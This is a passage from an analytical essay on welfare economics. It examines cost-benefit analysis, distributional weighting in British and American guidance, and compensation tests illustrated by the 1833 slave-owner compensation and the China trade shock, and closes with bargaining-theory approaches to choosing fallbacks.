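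Duncan Kennedy, of Harvard Law School, extended the criticism in 1981 to cost-benefit analysis of legal rights in general. An analyst can value a resident's interest in clean air at the price the resident would pay to get it or the price the resident would accept to give it up. Using the second price supports more regulation, and efficiency alone gives no reason to choose either. Kennedy thought this left analysts free to reach the results they favoured politically.

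Posner eventually conceded that wealth maximisation "ratifies and perfects an essentially arbitrary distribution of wealth" (quoted in Farber (2003), *What (If Anything) Can Economics Say About Equity?*). He still thought it the most useful economic measure of social welfare and held that almost everyone would have agreed in advance to common-law rules that maximise wealth. Farber accepts this only for rules that don't strongly affect people's preferences or the distribution of wealth. A rule about late delivery of goods between merchants might qualify, since each merchant is sometimes the buyer and sometimes the seller, but a rule about who may pollute whose neighbourhood probably doesn't.

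In 1985 Posner considered a harder case. A poor family needs a growth hormone for a child who will otherwise be a dwarf, but a rich hobbyist outbids them because he wants to grow a giant gerbil. Posner suggested that objections to selling it to the hobbyist might be superficial, because charity could help the family and selling to the highest bidder might eventually make the hormone more plentiful and cheaper. Either might happen, but both replies depend on the child getting the hormone some other way, so they don't show that the hobbyist's use was more valuable.

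Glick and Lozada restate these criticisms and apply them to the whole field of law and economics. They observe that Pareto's criterion is useless to a judge, because a lawsuit always has a loser, and that legal scholars therefore turned to the Kaldor and Hicks tests without telling students about the tests' defects. They also argue that the field serves to justify outcomes that favour the economically powerful, whatever its practitioners intend, and they trace its early growth to conservative funding. The funding has no bearing on whether the tests are sound. Their stronger argument is the algebra of WTP, which shows that the valuations tilt towards the rich. Empirical evidence would be needed to show how often courts and agencies have actually moved wealth upward as a result.

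### Distributional weights

If adding up WTP multiplies each harm by the victim's wealth, analysts can undo this by giving poorer people's gains and losses more weight. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its official guide to appraising public spending, uses the formula

weight = (national median income ÷ median income of the group)¹·³.

Analysts first adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children. The exponent measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as income rises. With an exponent of 1, as in the logarithmic model, an extra pound is worth half as much to a group with twice the income. With an exponent of 1.3, it is worth about 41 per cent as much.

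Suppose that the national median income is £30,000. A new road would save time worth £10 million to commuters with a median income of £60,000 and cause noise that costs residents on £15,000 a total of £4 million. Without weights, the road has a net benefit of £6 million. With a weight of 0.41 for the commuters and 2.46 for the residents, the benefit is £4.1 million and the cost is £9.8 million, so the road has a net cost of about £5.8 million. Any exponent above about 0.66 would make the road fail, so its exact value is not critical here, though it would be in a closer case.

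For the dump, weights with an exponent of 1 exactly cancel the effect of wealth. A's 8.6 and B's 0.95 then count equally, so the site beside A has the lower total cost because it is 5 units cheaper to prepare. But the weights don't remove the effect of legal rights. A resident with the median income has a weight of 1, so the factory's gain still has to exceed 63 or 172, depending on who holds the right.

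Analysts can also overcorrect for differences in wealth. Agencies often use a single average value for a small reduction in the risk of death, whatever the incomes of the people at risk. This already removes the effect of individual wealth, so analysts who add income weights count a poor person's safety for more than a rich person's.

Weights can also favour wasteful policies. In the road example, a pound counts six times as much for the residents as for the commuters. A scheme that cost the commuters £5 for every £1 that reached the residents would therefore pass, although a direct payment could help the residents much more cheaply. Someone who cares about equality has as much reason as anyone to prefer the payment, if the government would make it.

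### Official guidance in Britain and the United States

In its guidance, the UK government allows analysts to weight costs and benefits by income but does not make this routine. It expects a clear analysis of who gains and who loses when redistribution is an objective or the effects on distribution are highly significant. Officials must not reject a proposal merely because its ratio of benefits to costs falls below a threshold, and even a ratio below one can be good value if analysts couldn't express large benefits in money. Analysts always compare proposals with "business as usual", the outcome they expect if current arrangements continue, so the baseline is a forecast that includes existing property and law.

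Readers differ on how much the 2026 edition of the Green Book changed. Commentators in Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomed firmer guidance to use distributional weighting where relevant. *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, on a London government data site, describes a renewed emphasis on distributional and spatial analysis but no major new guidance on how investment affects particular places.

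American policy has changed direction twice in a few years. President Clinton's 1993 executive order requires federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of major regulations, and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explains how in Circular A-4. Under the OMB (2003) version, agencies should describe distributional effects separately, so the main total counts a dollar equally whoever receives it.

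In November 2023 OMB replaced Circular A-4 with a version that allowed income weights. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie 2025) reports that the new version recommended an exponent of 1.4 for the weights, slightly higher than Britain's. Agencies still had to present unweighted estimates, and OMB told them not to treat the weighted estimates as primary if those were less informative.

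Critics thought that even this went too far. The economist Viscusi, who reviewed the draft for OMB, urged it to abandon the weights and later called them the most problematic part of the new circular. Kenkel, another economist, complained that the revision departed from standard efficiency-based analysis. *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective*, a paper from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, defends weighting as feasible for many agencies and as a way to overcome bias against people with lower incomes. Kenkel is right about standard practice, but it also uses weights, all set to one, and that choice needs a defence as much as any other.

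The new circular began to apply to proposed rules in March 2024. An executive order at the end of January 2025 called for its withdrawal, and in February OMB rescinded it and reinstated the 2003 text. This is probably why Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, dates the withdrawal to January while Dudley, of George Washington University, dates it to February.

### Leaving redistribution to the tax system

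The most influential reply to the demand for weights accepts that inequality matters but holds that taxes and benefits should address it. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made this argument in 1994. Suppose courts made richer defendants pay higher damages, so that earning another 100 units raised a person's expected liability by 1 unit. This would discourage work about as much as an extra 1 per cent income tax. It would also distort how carefully people behave, since damages would no longer match the harm done. A tax that redistributed the same amount would still discourage work but would not distort care, so they concluded that legal rules should be efficient and redistribution should be done through taxes.

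The dump example shows how strong this argument can be. Under the unweighted analysis, the dump goes beside B, at an extra cost of 5 units. If A pays that cost and gives B 1.05 units, which is B's WTA, A spends 6.05 units to avoid a harm that A would have paid 8.6 to escape. A is then better off than if the dump were beside A, and B is no worse off than if there were no dump. Under the weighted analysis, the dump would have gone beside A, and this arrangement would have been missed.

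The arrangement depends on A's payment, which cost-benefit analysis doesn't require. An income tax is a poor substitute for that payment because it depends on what people earn, not on whether they live beside a dump. Kaplow and Shavell compare two ways of redistributing the same amount, so their comparison no longer describes the choice a court or agency faces if the legislature will not raise the tax.

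The division of labour also requires governments to judge tax rules by something other than an unweighted total. If agencies leave distribution out of their other decisions because the tax system will deal with it, they can't consistently leave it out when they write the tax rules. Suppose a new tax credit rule would move 20 units from A to B and cost 1 unit to administer. An unweighted analysis counts the transfer as zero and the rule as a loss of 1, however poor B is. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, summarises an argument by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant, of the Tax Law Center, that the cost-benefit analysis the White House requires gives little useful guidance on such rules. Leiserson, in *Reforming regulation*, proposes exempting them from the requirement.

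## When the losers are actually paid

Kaldor's test approves the move from (90, 10) to (60, 60) whether or not B compensates A. If B compensates A in full, they end at (90, 30), and A keeps the full value of the original holding, however A acquired it. The test can also approve a reform that makes the poorer person worse off. A move from (90, 10) to (115, 5) passes, and B loses half of the original holding unless A pays B 5 units.

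Amartya Sen argued in 1979 that this leaves very little use for compensation tests. *Harming Irreparably* (DeMartino 2015) sets out both parts of the argument. If the winners compensate the losers in full, the result is a Pareto improvement, so no further test is needed. If the winners could compensate the losers but don't, the losers remain worse off, and Sen asked, "why is that an improvement?"

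Governments compensate some losers and not others. Britain paid slave owners when it abolished slavery, while the United States left most of the workers who lost from Chinese imports to bear their losses.

### The £20 million

The preamble to the *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833*, in the Irish Statute Book, calls it "just and expedient" to free the people held as slaves in the British colonies. It also calls for "a reasonable Compensation" to those "hitherto entitled to the Services of such Slaves". Parliament granted £20 million for the compensation. The enslaved received nothing, according to the summary of *The price of emancipation* (2010), a history of the payments.

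*The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) traces part of the money through the Bank of England's archive. The Act freed more than 800,000 people, so the grant came to at most £25 per person freed. The total was nearly £2 billion in 2022 prices, but that understates its weight in a much smaller economy. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) puts it at about 5 per cent of GDP. The government borrowed £15 million from a syndicate led by Nathan Mayer Rothschild and Moses Montefiore and paid the rest in government stock. It made the last payments on the debt in 2015.

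The money went to a wide group. Draper, in *The Price of Emancipation*, counts over 40,000 awards in a parliamentary return of 1838. One recipient, John Beckles Hyndman, was an English barrister whose son doubted that he had ever taken a case. He received over £40,000 for 791 enslaved people on two plantations. Historians at University College London report in *Raising awareness of the legacies of British slave ownership* that up to a tenth of the British elite benefited directly from slave-ownership. Creditors could also claim. The grandson of a governor of Tobago applied for compensation on the family's estates but lost it to mortgage lenders and others with prior claims.

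The owners received labour as well. Children under six became free at once, but everyone else became an "apprenticed labourer". According to King's Collections, former owners could make apprentices work without pay for three quarters of the working week, for between four and six years. Apprentices earned wages in the remaining quarter, and those who wanted freedom sooner had to save enough to buy it from the people who had enslaved them.

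### Whose loss counted

Whether the owners had a loss to compensate depends on the baseline. Suppose an enslaved worker produces 50 units a year, of which the owner keeps 40 and spends 10 on the worker's food and shelter. After emancipation the worker keeps all 50.

If the baseline is the law before the Act, the right to the worker's labour is part of the owner's endowment. Emancipation then costs the owner 40 units a year, and the no-loser rule forbids it unless somebody compensates the owner. The worker could do so and still gain, since freedom is worth something beyond income. Apprenticeship came close to this arrangement. Taxpayers could compensate the owner instead, but then any taxpayer who valued abolition at less than they paid for it would lose.

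If the baseline is that people own their own labour, the owner has been taking 40 units a year from the worker. Ending this deprives the owner of nothing he was entitled to, and any compensation should go to the worker for what the owner has already taken. Changing the baseline reverses the direction of payment, even though the facts about production and consumption are the same.

The result also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. If only free people counted, emancipation would be a loss of 40 to the owner with no gain to the worker to offset it, and it would pass only if other free people were willing to pay for it. Parliament did not go that far, since it gave justice to the enslaved as a reason for the Act. But when it paid compensation, it counted the owners' losses and ignored what the enslaved people had lost through slavery.

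The Pareto criterion doesn't determine which of these baselines is right. It can compare states only after someone has decided what each person holds to begin with, which was the whole dispute in 1833. Someone who accepts the no-loser rule for ordinary property could still reject the owners' claim by denying that a person can be property. That denial requires a theory of rights, which we can then apply to A's 90 units too.

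The payment can be defended on practical grounds. Anson and Bennett describe it as part of the compromise that helped to secure abolition. Marginal Revolution calls it compensation or a bribe that got the owners to accept the deal, and views it more favourably than those who were outraged to learn how recently the debt had been paid off. If the alternative was years more of slavery, paying may well have been right. That would not mean the owners were entitled to the money, just as a kidnapper is not entitled to a ransom even if the family is right to pay it. The defence shows that the owners had the power to delay abolition, and the size of the payment partly reflects that power.

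### Workers exposed to Chinese imports

The United States granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization the following year. In *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) describe how the upheaval that followed reshaped the labour markets of manufacturing towns over two decades.

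Their main evidence is a comparison of *commuting zones*, groups of counties that serve as local labour markets. Some zones specialised in goods that China began to export, such as furniture, and others didn't. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), the same three economists followed the zones to 2019, nine years after the growth in imports levelled off. Greater import competition reduced the share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs by about 1.5 percentage points. The share with any job fell by 86 per cent of that amount, so most of those people didn't find other work. Few people moved away, apart from immigrants and adults aged 25 to 39. An earlier review by the same economists, *The China shock* (2016), reports that exposed workers changed jobs more often and earned less over their lifetimes.

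Between 2000 and 2019, income per head also rose by 1.76 percentage points less in a zone with high exposure (the 75th percentile) than in one with low exposure (the 25th). This estimate is fairly imprecise, but the gap in 2015 was larger and more precisely estimated. The income measure includes government benefits, so this gap remained after state support. Hanson told GPB, an American public broadcaster, that transfers replaced only about 15 per cent of the lost income. Most of the extra money came through Social Security and Medicare, which people generally receive after they retire or become too disabled to work, while benefits for poor households barely changed.

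Comparisons between zones show only relative losses, and every zone could gain even if some gained less than others. Autor and colleagues therefore compared the income losses with estimates of how much Chinese goods lowered prices. Even with generous estimates, a substantial number of zones became poorer in absolute terms. The country as a whole gained a little, so opening to China seems to pass a compensation test while leaving some people worse off.

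The size of the losses is open to dispute. A critique from AEI, an American think tank, discusses two re-analyses of the group's 2013 estimates. One found that the effect of imports was about a fifth smaller during the years of the shock. The other found an effect a third larger, but it implied smaller job losses because exposure varied less between zones in its data. Both results still imply losses, and the dispute over their size does not affect the finding that transfers replaced little of them.

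### Kaldor's division of labour

Kaldor left politicians to decide whether to compensate the landlords, and he thought the landlords' fate "wholly irrelevant" to the argument for free trade. This division of labour is sensible if politicians then make that decision. Economists can tell a legislature that free trade with compensation would harm nobody, and the legislature can decide whether to pay the compensation.

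But free trade with compensation and free trade without it are different policies. In the two-person example, the first leads to (90, 30) and the second to (60, 60), and an economist who avoids comparing people's welfare can call only the first an improvement on (90, 10). If the economist endorses "the reform" and the legislature does nothing further, the result is (60, 60). Someone who cares about equality may welcome that outcome when A, the loser, is rich. In the exposed American towns, however, the earnings losses were concentrated among low-wage workers.

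Hicks described a "hard-boiled attitude" among economists of his day, who rejected all compensation on the grounds that people should have allowed for such risks. The slave owners received £20 million even though their claim was weak by that standard. Parliament had abolished the slave trade in 1807, so they had a quarter of a century to see that slavery itself might follow. A furniture worker choosing a trade in 1985 had much less warning of what China would export in 2005.

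### Gains over many projects

A more ambitious defence of compensation tests applies to policies as a group rather than one at a time. If a government adopts every project whose benefits exceed its costs, someone who loses from one will gain from others, and nearly everyone should gain overall across a lifetime, so nobody needs to arrange payments case by case. DeMartino traces versions of this argument to Hicks in 1941 and Polinsky in 1972, and considers it the best available defence of the tests. He grants that if everyone did gain in the long run, Sen's objection would lose its force.

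Probability theory supports the argument under the right conditions. Suppose each project gives a person 3 units or takes away 2, with equal chances and independently of every other project. Half the population is behind after one project, about 11 per cent after 25, and fewer than 2 per cent after 100.

Suppose that the richer half of the population has a 65 per cent chance of gaining from each project and the poorer half a 35 per cent chance. The average gain per project is unchanged, but a poorer person loses a quarter of a unit per project on average. About 63 per cent of the poorer half have lost overall after 25 projects, and about 83 per cent after 100. Adding projects helps gains offset losses when the losses are independent, but it makes things worse when they keep falling on the same people.

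The long-run defence also requires losses to be small compared with what people own. Polinsky assumed that no loss, or run of losses, would bankrupt anyone and so end their part in the "game". Even with equal chances, someone who starts with 10 units has a 16 to 19 per cent probability of running out at some point, while for someone who starts with 90 the probability is less than one in a million. The defence therefore works better for people who are already rich, because they can absorb losses while they wait for gains.

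Zerbe and Scott, in *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, tested the idea with a computer simulation and suggested that it replace hypothetical compensation as the justification for cost-benefit analysis. In each run, a government carried out up to 100 projects whose benefits exceeded their costs. It divided the costs among income groups according to their shares of US income tax and gave the benefits to people chosen at random. With about 20 or more projects, roughly 90 per cent of people ended up ahead. The other 10 per cent corresponds to the highest tax brackets, which paid about 70 per cent of the costs.

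This is less reassuring than it sounds, because much of the pattern comes from a tax system that charges the rich far more than the poor, which is itself a standing form of redistribution. People in the simulation can lose only tax money, so no project closes a factory or floods a village. Zerbe and Scott also acknowledge that real benefits and costs are not randomly distributed, partly because of political patronage.

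The American trade evidence supports the same conclusion. Employment losses were concentrated in zones with relatively few college graduates. In North Hickory, North Carolina, 43 per cent of the working-age population worked in manufacturing in 2000, and fewer than 16 per cent had a bachelor's degree. DeMartino adds that investors and high earners gained from successive rounds of trade liberalisation, financial liberalisation and tax reform, while many displaced workers never regained their old wages. Such persistent absolute losses count against the defence, though rising inequality alone would not refute it, because the poor might still gain a little. Valuing harms by willingness to pay also violates the condition of independence, as with the town that puts every dump beside B.

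The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, whom DeMartino quotes, asks whether people would rather be born into a society that forbade every innovation that hurt somebody, and so stayed at $3 a day, or into one that allowed innovation and reached $137. Almost everyone would choose the second. This is a strong argument against the no-loser rule, but it doesn't show that innovation must go uncompensated, and McCloskey herself allows for a safety net like Norway's. Much of the gain also goes to people born later, which doesn't help a blacksmith whom the car put out of work in middle age.

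### Harms that money does not repair

DeMartino's deeper objection is that the long-run defence assumes that enough money can make up for any harm. This follows from the standard assumption that people will always trade some of one good for enough of another. He doubts that assumption holds for death, disgrace or the destruction of a community, and asks whether one father in a thousand would be indifferent between his child and a payment for the child's death. He also thinks later payment can't cancel the wrong of violating a fundamental right.

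Strictly applied, Kaldor's test rejects a change if no sum would satisfy a person who stands to lose, because the winners can't compensate that person. But the change can wrongly pass if analysts substitute a number that is easier to obtain, such as lost earnings. A defender of the test can also reply that people often accept small risks of death for money, by taking dangerous jobs for higher pay. That reply works for a new road that slightly raises everyone's risk, but it is much weaker when the victims are known in advance, as when a dam will flood a particular valley.

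DeMartino thinks that when harms can't be repaired, an apology or public recognition may do more than cash, and a payment can matter as an admission of wrongdoing. In 1833 the owners' loss of income was much easier to express in money than the harm to the enslaved. Parliament offered the enslaved no payment and didn't recognise in the compensation clauses that they had a claim.

### What it costs to pay

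A government that wants to pay the losers has to raise the money through taxes, which use up part of the gain. It also has to find the losers, which can be even harder. Suppose that 100 workers lose their jobs to imports and are each 10 units worse off, while everyone else gains 2,000 units in total. The change easily passes Kaldor's test. But 300 other workers lose similar jobs in the same year because of new machinery or bad management, and officials can't tell the two groups apart. Paying all 400 in full would cost 4,000 units, twice what the winners gained. Spending only 1,000 would give each worker 2.5 units, so those displaced by imports would recover only a quarter of their loss.

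In 1833 this was less of an obstacle, because the colonies kept registers of enslaved people and the Act applied to those on them. The process was still laborious, with a commission judging the claims and payments continuing until 1843. In the account that Anson and Bennett transcribed, ten names accounted for over 8,000 of some 13,500 transactions, and for £2.2 million of the £3.4 million total. The largest were partners in London banks and merchant firms, who collected the owners' money for a commission.

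Compensation is usually easier to pay for property than for a livelihood, because property has a title and often a market price. Nobody holds a title to a job in a furniture factory, let alone to the customers of a café across the road. So even a government that sincerely tries to compensate everyone will tend to pay owners first and most fully.

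## Bargaining over gains and the choice of fallback

The no-loser rule permits every division of the 120 units between (110, 10) and (90, 30). Compensation tests don't help to choose among these divisions, because all of them pass. Bargaining theory picks one, but only after someone specifies the *disagreement point*, or fallback, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree.

### The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions

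Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, describe two steps in the standard theory. It reduces a dispute to a set of feasible outcomes and a disagreement point, and then selects one outcome from the set. John Nash, an American mathematician, proposed in 1950 that the parties choose the outcome with the largest product of gains,

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B),

where d_A and d_B are their utilities at the disagreement point. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution. They first asked how much each party would gain if the other gained nothing, and then chose the efficient outcome that gives both parties the same fraction of that maximum.

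Suppose utility equals units held and the fallback is (90, 10). If A gains x of the 20 new units, B gains 20 − x. Nash's solution maximises the product of these gains, x(20 − x), which is largest when x is 10, so the outcome is (100, 20). Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution is the same, because each person could gain at most 20 and each gets half of that. From a fallback of (50, 50), both solutions give (60, 60).

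Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, derived a solution both from axioms and from a model of how people negotiate. One axiom is that the units used to measure a person's utility must not affect the result. If we double A's scale, the product of the two people's gains doubles for every outcome, so the same outcome still has the largest product. The solution therefore avoids the comparisons between people that worried Robbins.

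In these examples, each person gets their fallback plus half the surplus, so any gap in the fallback passes in full to the outcome.

The result also depends on which outcomes are feasible. The online essay *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* and the discussion below it give an example in which Alice and Bob share 100 tokens, which Alice can sell for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. If they can divide only the tokens, both solutions give them 50 each, worth 50 cents to Alice and $500 million to Bob. If Bob can also pay Alice, he takes all the tokens and gives her $500 million. One reader objected that this ignores how much better Bob is at selling tokens. The author replied that neither of them gets anything without the other's agreement, so they are equally necessary to the surplus.

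### How poverty weakens a bargainer

The fallback has a further effect if an extra unit is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Suppose that utility is the logarithm of wealth, that A starts with 900 units and B with 10, and that they can share another 100 if they agree how to divide them. If A gets x, the product of their gains is

ln((900 + x) / 900) × ln((110 − x) / 10).

This is largest when x is about 65, so the richer person gets almost two thirds of the new wealth. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives A about 63.

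At an equal split, the 50 units multiply B's wealth by six but make little difference to A. Moving one more unit to A increases A's gain by about 1.9 per cent and reduces B's by only about 0.9 per cent, so the product of the two gains rises. It stops rising when the two percentages are equal, at about 65 units for A. In a negotiation, A can risk letting the talks fail over a few units, but B has too much to lose.

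| B's starting wealth | A's share of the 100 units, if A starts with 900 |
|---|---|
| 900 | 50 |
| 100 | 54 |
| 10 | 65 |
| 1 | 76 |

A's own wealth matters much less once it is large. If B has 10 units and A has 900 million, A still gets only about 66.

*Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), a chapter in a book on democratic inclusion, describes a basic puzzle about free exchange. It argues that people should have power over a transaction in proportion to what they have at stake, but the person with less at stake often has more power because they can more easily do without an agreement. Marx saw this between workers and employers, where the worker's livelihood depends on the job but the employer can manage without any particular worker. The problem largely disappears in a perfectly competitive market where everyone can get credit and insurance, but actual markets always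 fall well short of this.

One remedy is to improve the poorer party's fallback, as unemployment insurance does. Suppose a public fund promises B 40 units if the talks fail, so that B's fallback rises from 10 to 50. A's share of the 100 units then drops from 65 to about 33, and B ends up with 77 units instead of 45. The fund pays nothing, because A and B reach an agreement.

### Threats

The table below applies Nash's solution to the reform, again with utility equal to units held. The total is always 120, and only the fallback changes.

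| Fallback | A and B without agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Present holdings | (90, 10) | (100, 20) |
| A can destroy everything B has, at no cost | (90, 0) | (105, 15) |
| Law breaks down and people fight over what is left | (40, 10) | (75, 45) |
| B recovers 30 units that A once took by force | (60, 40) | (70, 50) |
| Equal division | (50, 50) | (60, 60) |

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to bargaining with threats. Each party first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and these threats set the fallback. A threat helps the party making it if carrying it out would hurt the other party more than itself. If A could destroy 9 of B's units by giving up 5 of its own, the fallback would be (85, 1) and the result (102, 18), which is better for A than (100, 20). Nobody destroys anything, but B has to believe that A would give up 5 units to punish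 B. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when people deal with each other repeatedly.

The no-loser rule doesn't prevent A from benefiting in this way, because (102, 18) is still a Pareto improvement on (90, 10). Threats can also produce results that the rule forbids. If B could destroy 40 of A's units by giving up 5 of its own, the fallback would be (50, 5) and the result (82.5, 37.5), which leaves A worse off than before the reform.

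Esteban and Sákovics argue that power also affects how people divide the surplus. In their example, two siblings inherit ten euros. If they fought over the money in court, they would waste seven euros, and the sibling with the better lawyer would get two while the other got one. Nash's solution divides the seven equally, giving them 5.5 and 4.5. But if the siblings first divide three euros two to one, they still have seven to argue about, and the stronger sibling would again do better in a dispute. Repeating this reasoning until nothing is left gives the stronger sibling two thirds of the inheritance. If A's strength relative to B's were nine to one in every such dispute, A would get 108 of the 120 units. This method may well predict the outcome better than an equal split of the surplus, but it makes the division depend even more on who would win a fight.

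The American political philosopher John Rawls thought that such bargains could not be a model of fairness. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) criticised an example by the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite about two musicians, Matthew and Luke, who disturb each other when they play at the same time. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather have both of them play at once than neither, while Luke, a pianist, would rather have silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and Braithwaite's analysis gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls pointed out that if Matthew were a drummer who didn't care whether Luke played, the same reasoning would let him play whenever he liked, and Luke would lose his evenings only because noise bothers Luke more.

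Rawls accepted that this kind of analysis might describe how amoral egoists behave. For a fair result, he wanted people to agree on general principles before they knew which cases would arise, so that nobody could tailor the principles to their own advantage. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, notes that Rawls later applied the objection to whole societies. Bargaining advantages build up over time through luck and past injustice, and Rawls held that a fair agreement must remove them. That requirement would exclude (90, 10) as a fallback if A's 90 units came from such advantages, but it doesn't tell B how to get A to negotiate on other terms.

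### Buchanan's natural distribution

In Buchanan's example of disarmament, two people living without law hold 10 and 2 units before they reach an agreement. He called such a pattern of holdings the *natural distribution*. It settles when more effort at stealing or guarding is no longer worthwhile.

This fallback has the advantage that nobody can do better by abandoning the agreement and fighting, at least while relative strength stays the same. But Buchanan acknowledged that if people were very unequal, the first contract might resemble slavery, with the weak working for the strong in return for slightly more than they could keep in a lawless world.

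Nobody can observe the natural distribution of a modern society, and it might not resemble present holdings. A person whose 90 units are shares and bank deposits needs courts and registries to hold them at all. If A would keep only 40 units without law, and B would keep 10, bargaining from there gives (75, 45), which is much worse for A than bargaining from the status quo. A landowner with a loyal private army might do better than A. The natural distribution therefore can't serve as a general defence of the holdings that the law now protects.

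### Gauthier's masters and slaves

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier accepted that morality should come from bargains that benefit everyone, but he wanted to remove the gains from coercion before the bargaining began. He imagined a society where masters spend a lot on forcing slaves to work, and the slaves suffer from the force. Both would gain if the masters gave up coercion and the slaves served them willingly, so a bargain seems possible. But once the masters do so, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving them.

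Suppose that under slavery the master has 50 units after spending 20 on guards, and the slave has 10. Without the guards, and with the same work, they would have 80 units in total. Nash's solution gives (60, 20) from a fallback of (50, 10), and the no-loser rule permits this. But suppose that each could earn 30 by living apart from the other. Once the guards are gone, the former slave leaves, because 30 units is better than 20. If they bargain from (30, 30) instead, they divide the 80 units into (40, 40), and both have a reason to stay.

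Gauthier set the fallback with a condition adapted from John Locke, that nobody may better their own position through interaction that worsens someone else's. To apply it, we compare what happened to a person with what would have happened if the other party had been absent. The master left the slave worse off than the slave would have been in the master's absence, so the master's gains from slavery don't count towards the fallback. Gauthier's rule for the bargain itself gives the same result as Kalai and Smorodinsky's when there are two people.

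In the reform, removing the gains from coercion might mean returning 30 units that A took from B by force, which gives a fallback of (60, 40) and a result of (70, 50). This requires knowing how the holdings were acquired. After several generations of inheritance and trade, it may be impossible to say how much of A's 90 units came from theft, and the people it was taken from may have left no heirs. If A got all 90 units by being more talented or by finding better land, and harmed nobody, the fallback stays at (90, 10).

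The story's lesson about power is also limited. The bargain collapses because the masters give up their means of coercion. If they kept their weapons in storage, the former slaves might go on serving for 20 units out of fear. Gauthier's argument shows that people have little reason to keep a coerced bargain once the coercion has gone, but masters could still choose not to disarm. His condition therefore needs a moral argument as well as an appeal to self-interest.

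### Equal division

A simpler approach ignores history and makes an equal share everyone's fallback. The economists Duncan Foley and Hal Varian developed a theory of fairness that supports this choice. In 1967 Foley proposed that an allocation is equitable if nobody prefers another person's bundle of goods to their own. In 1974 Varian called an allocation fair if it meets this condition and is also Pareto efficient.

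People can reach such an allocation by trading from equal shares. In the earlier economy with 30 loaves and 30 bottles, A spends two thirds of any income on bread and B spends two thirds on wine. Each starts with 15 loaves and 15 bottles. In a competitive market a loaf costs the same as a bottle, so A ends up with 20 loaves and 10 bottles, and B with 10 loaves and 20 bottles. Both prefer this to their original shares. Neither envies the other, because they had equal incomes and could have bought each other's bundle. The result is also efficient, by the first welfare theorem.

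Each person compares only bundles, using their own preferences, so the method doesn't compare A's welfare with B's. Economists can therefore avoid such comparisons and still have an alternative to the existing distribution. But the method doesn't show that equal division is fair when people have different needs, such as when B requires expensive medicine and A doesn't.

Talent causes another difficulty, because nobody can divide skill into equal shares. Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler showed in 1974 that when people produce goods and differ in ability, there may be no allocation that is both efficient and free of envy. For example, a surgeon, whose hour of work produces more than a porter's, might envy the porter's leisure while the porter envies the surgeon's income.

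### Boundaries as a source of fallbacks

Equal division may be fair, but A and B can't fall back on it if A holds 90 units and refuses to share them. In *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch observed that Nash's solution needs a fixed fallback, whereas in real negotiations people can affect what happens to each other after the talks fail. If someone makes an unacceptable threat during a business negotiation, the other party might have them arrested instead of going home. The fallback is stable only if something protects it from what happens in the negotiation.

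For many people, that protection comes from having a home they can return to. Critch generalised this to the boundaries of living systems, meaning the layers that separate them from their surroundings, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. He suggested that such boundaries might supply the disagreement points missing from bargaining theory. To find a disagreement point, we would first ask whether a physical boundary already separates the parties and is strong enough to protect them. If not, we would look for a social convention that protects a boundary. If there is no such convention, we would ask whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew their own positions.

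The proposal works best for the human body. Everyone has a body, so a rule against attacking people protects A and B equally. It also rules out slavery without requiring a history of property. A fence, however, protects whatever is inside it. If A's fence surrounds 90 units and B's surrounds 10, respecting both fences makes (90, 10) the fallback. Critch's final question might lead to a different fallback, since people who didn't know which fence would be theirs might not agree to such unequal enclosures. But he puts the question about physical strength first, so the existing boundary has priority if A can defend it.

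A commenter on the essay similarly objected that many existing boundaries are arbitrary or wrong and ought to be violated. The examples include national borders that don't match where people with different political preferences live, and almost all software patents. Critch's approach would need a way to tell such boundaries from those worth keeping.

Another commenter quoted the economist David Friedman, who thinks that property rests on shared expectations about which boundaries people will defend. If a neighbour demands a small payment for not dumping rubbish on Friedman's lawn, Friedman will refuse, even if resisting costs more than paying. This helps explain why boundaries last, but people could come to defend a boundary around stolen land just as stubbornly.

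A third commenter argued that no fallback for deciding what an AI should do would be acceptable to almost everyone. If Steve believes that heretics deserve torture and Bob is a heretic, Steve will reject any fallback that leaves heretics alone, and Bob will reject any in which an AI tortures him. The commenter would side with Bob by giving each person a meaningful say over the AI's goals that concern them. A rule against interfering with Bob's body would protect him similarly. Neither rule is neutral, since Steve loses under both, but protecting Bob seems right because he is the one who would be tortured.

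### The argument from equality to inequality

Even if society starts from an equal division, people may do better under an unequal arrangement. Rawls argued in 1958 that people with no special advantages would first accept equality and then allow inequalities that benefited everyone. Higher pay might lead some people to work harder, and he described the resulting inequalities as "concessions to human nature". He developed the argument in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and the philosopher Brian Barry later restated it.

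*The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited* (Fisher and McClennen, 2011) sets out the argument in two stages. First, differences in talent and starting position are morally arbitrary, meaning that nobody deserves them, so the initial distribution should be equal. Second, if some unequal distribution would make everyone better off, it would be irrational to insist on equality. Rawls added that society should choose the efficient alternative that is best for the worse-off group, which he called the *difference principle*.

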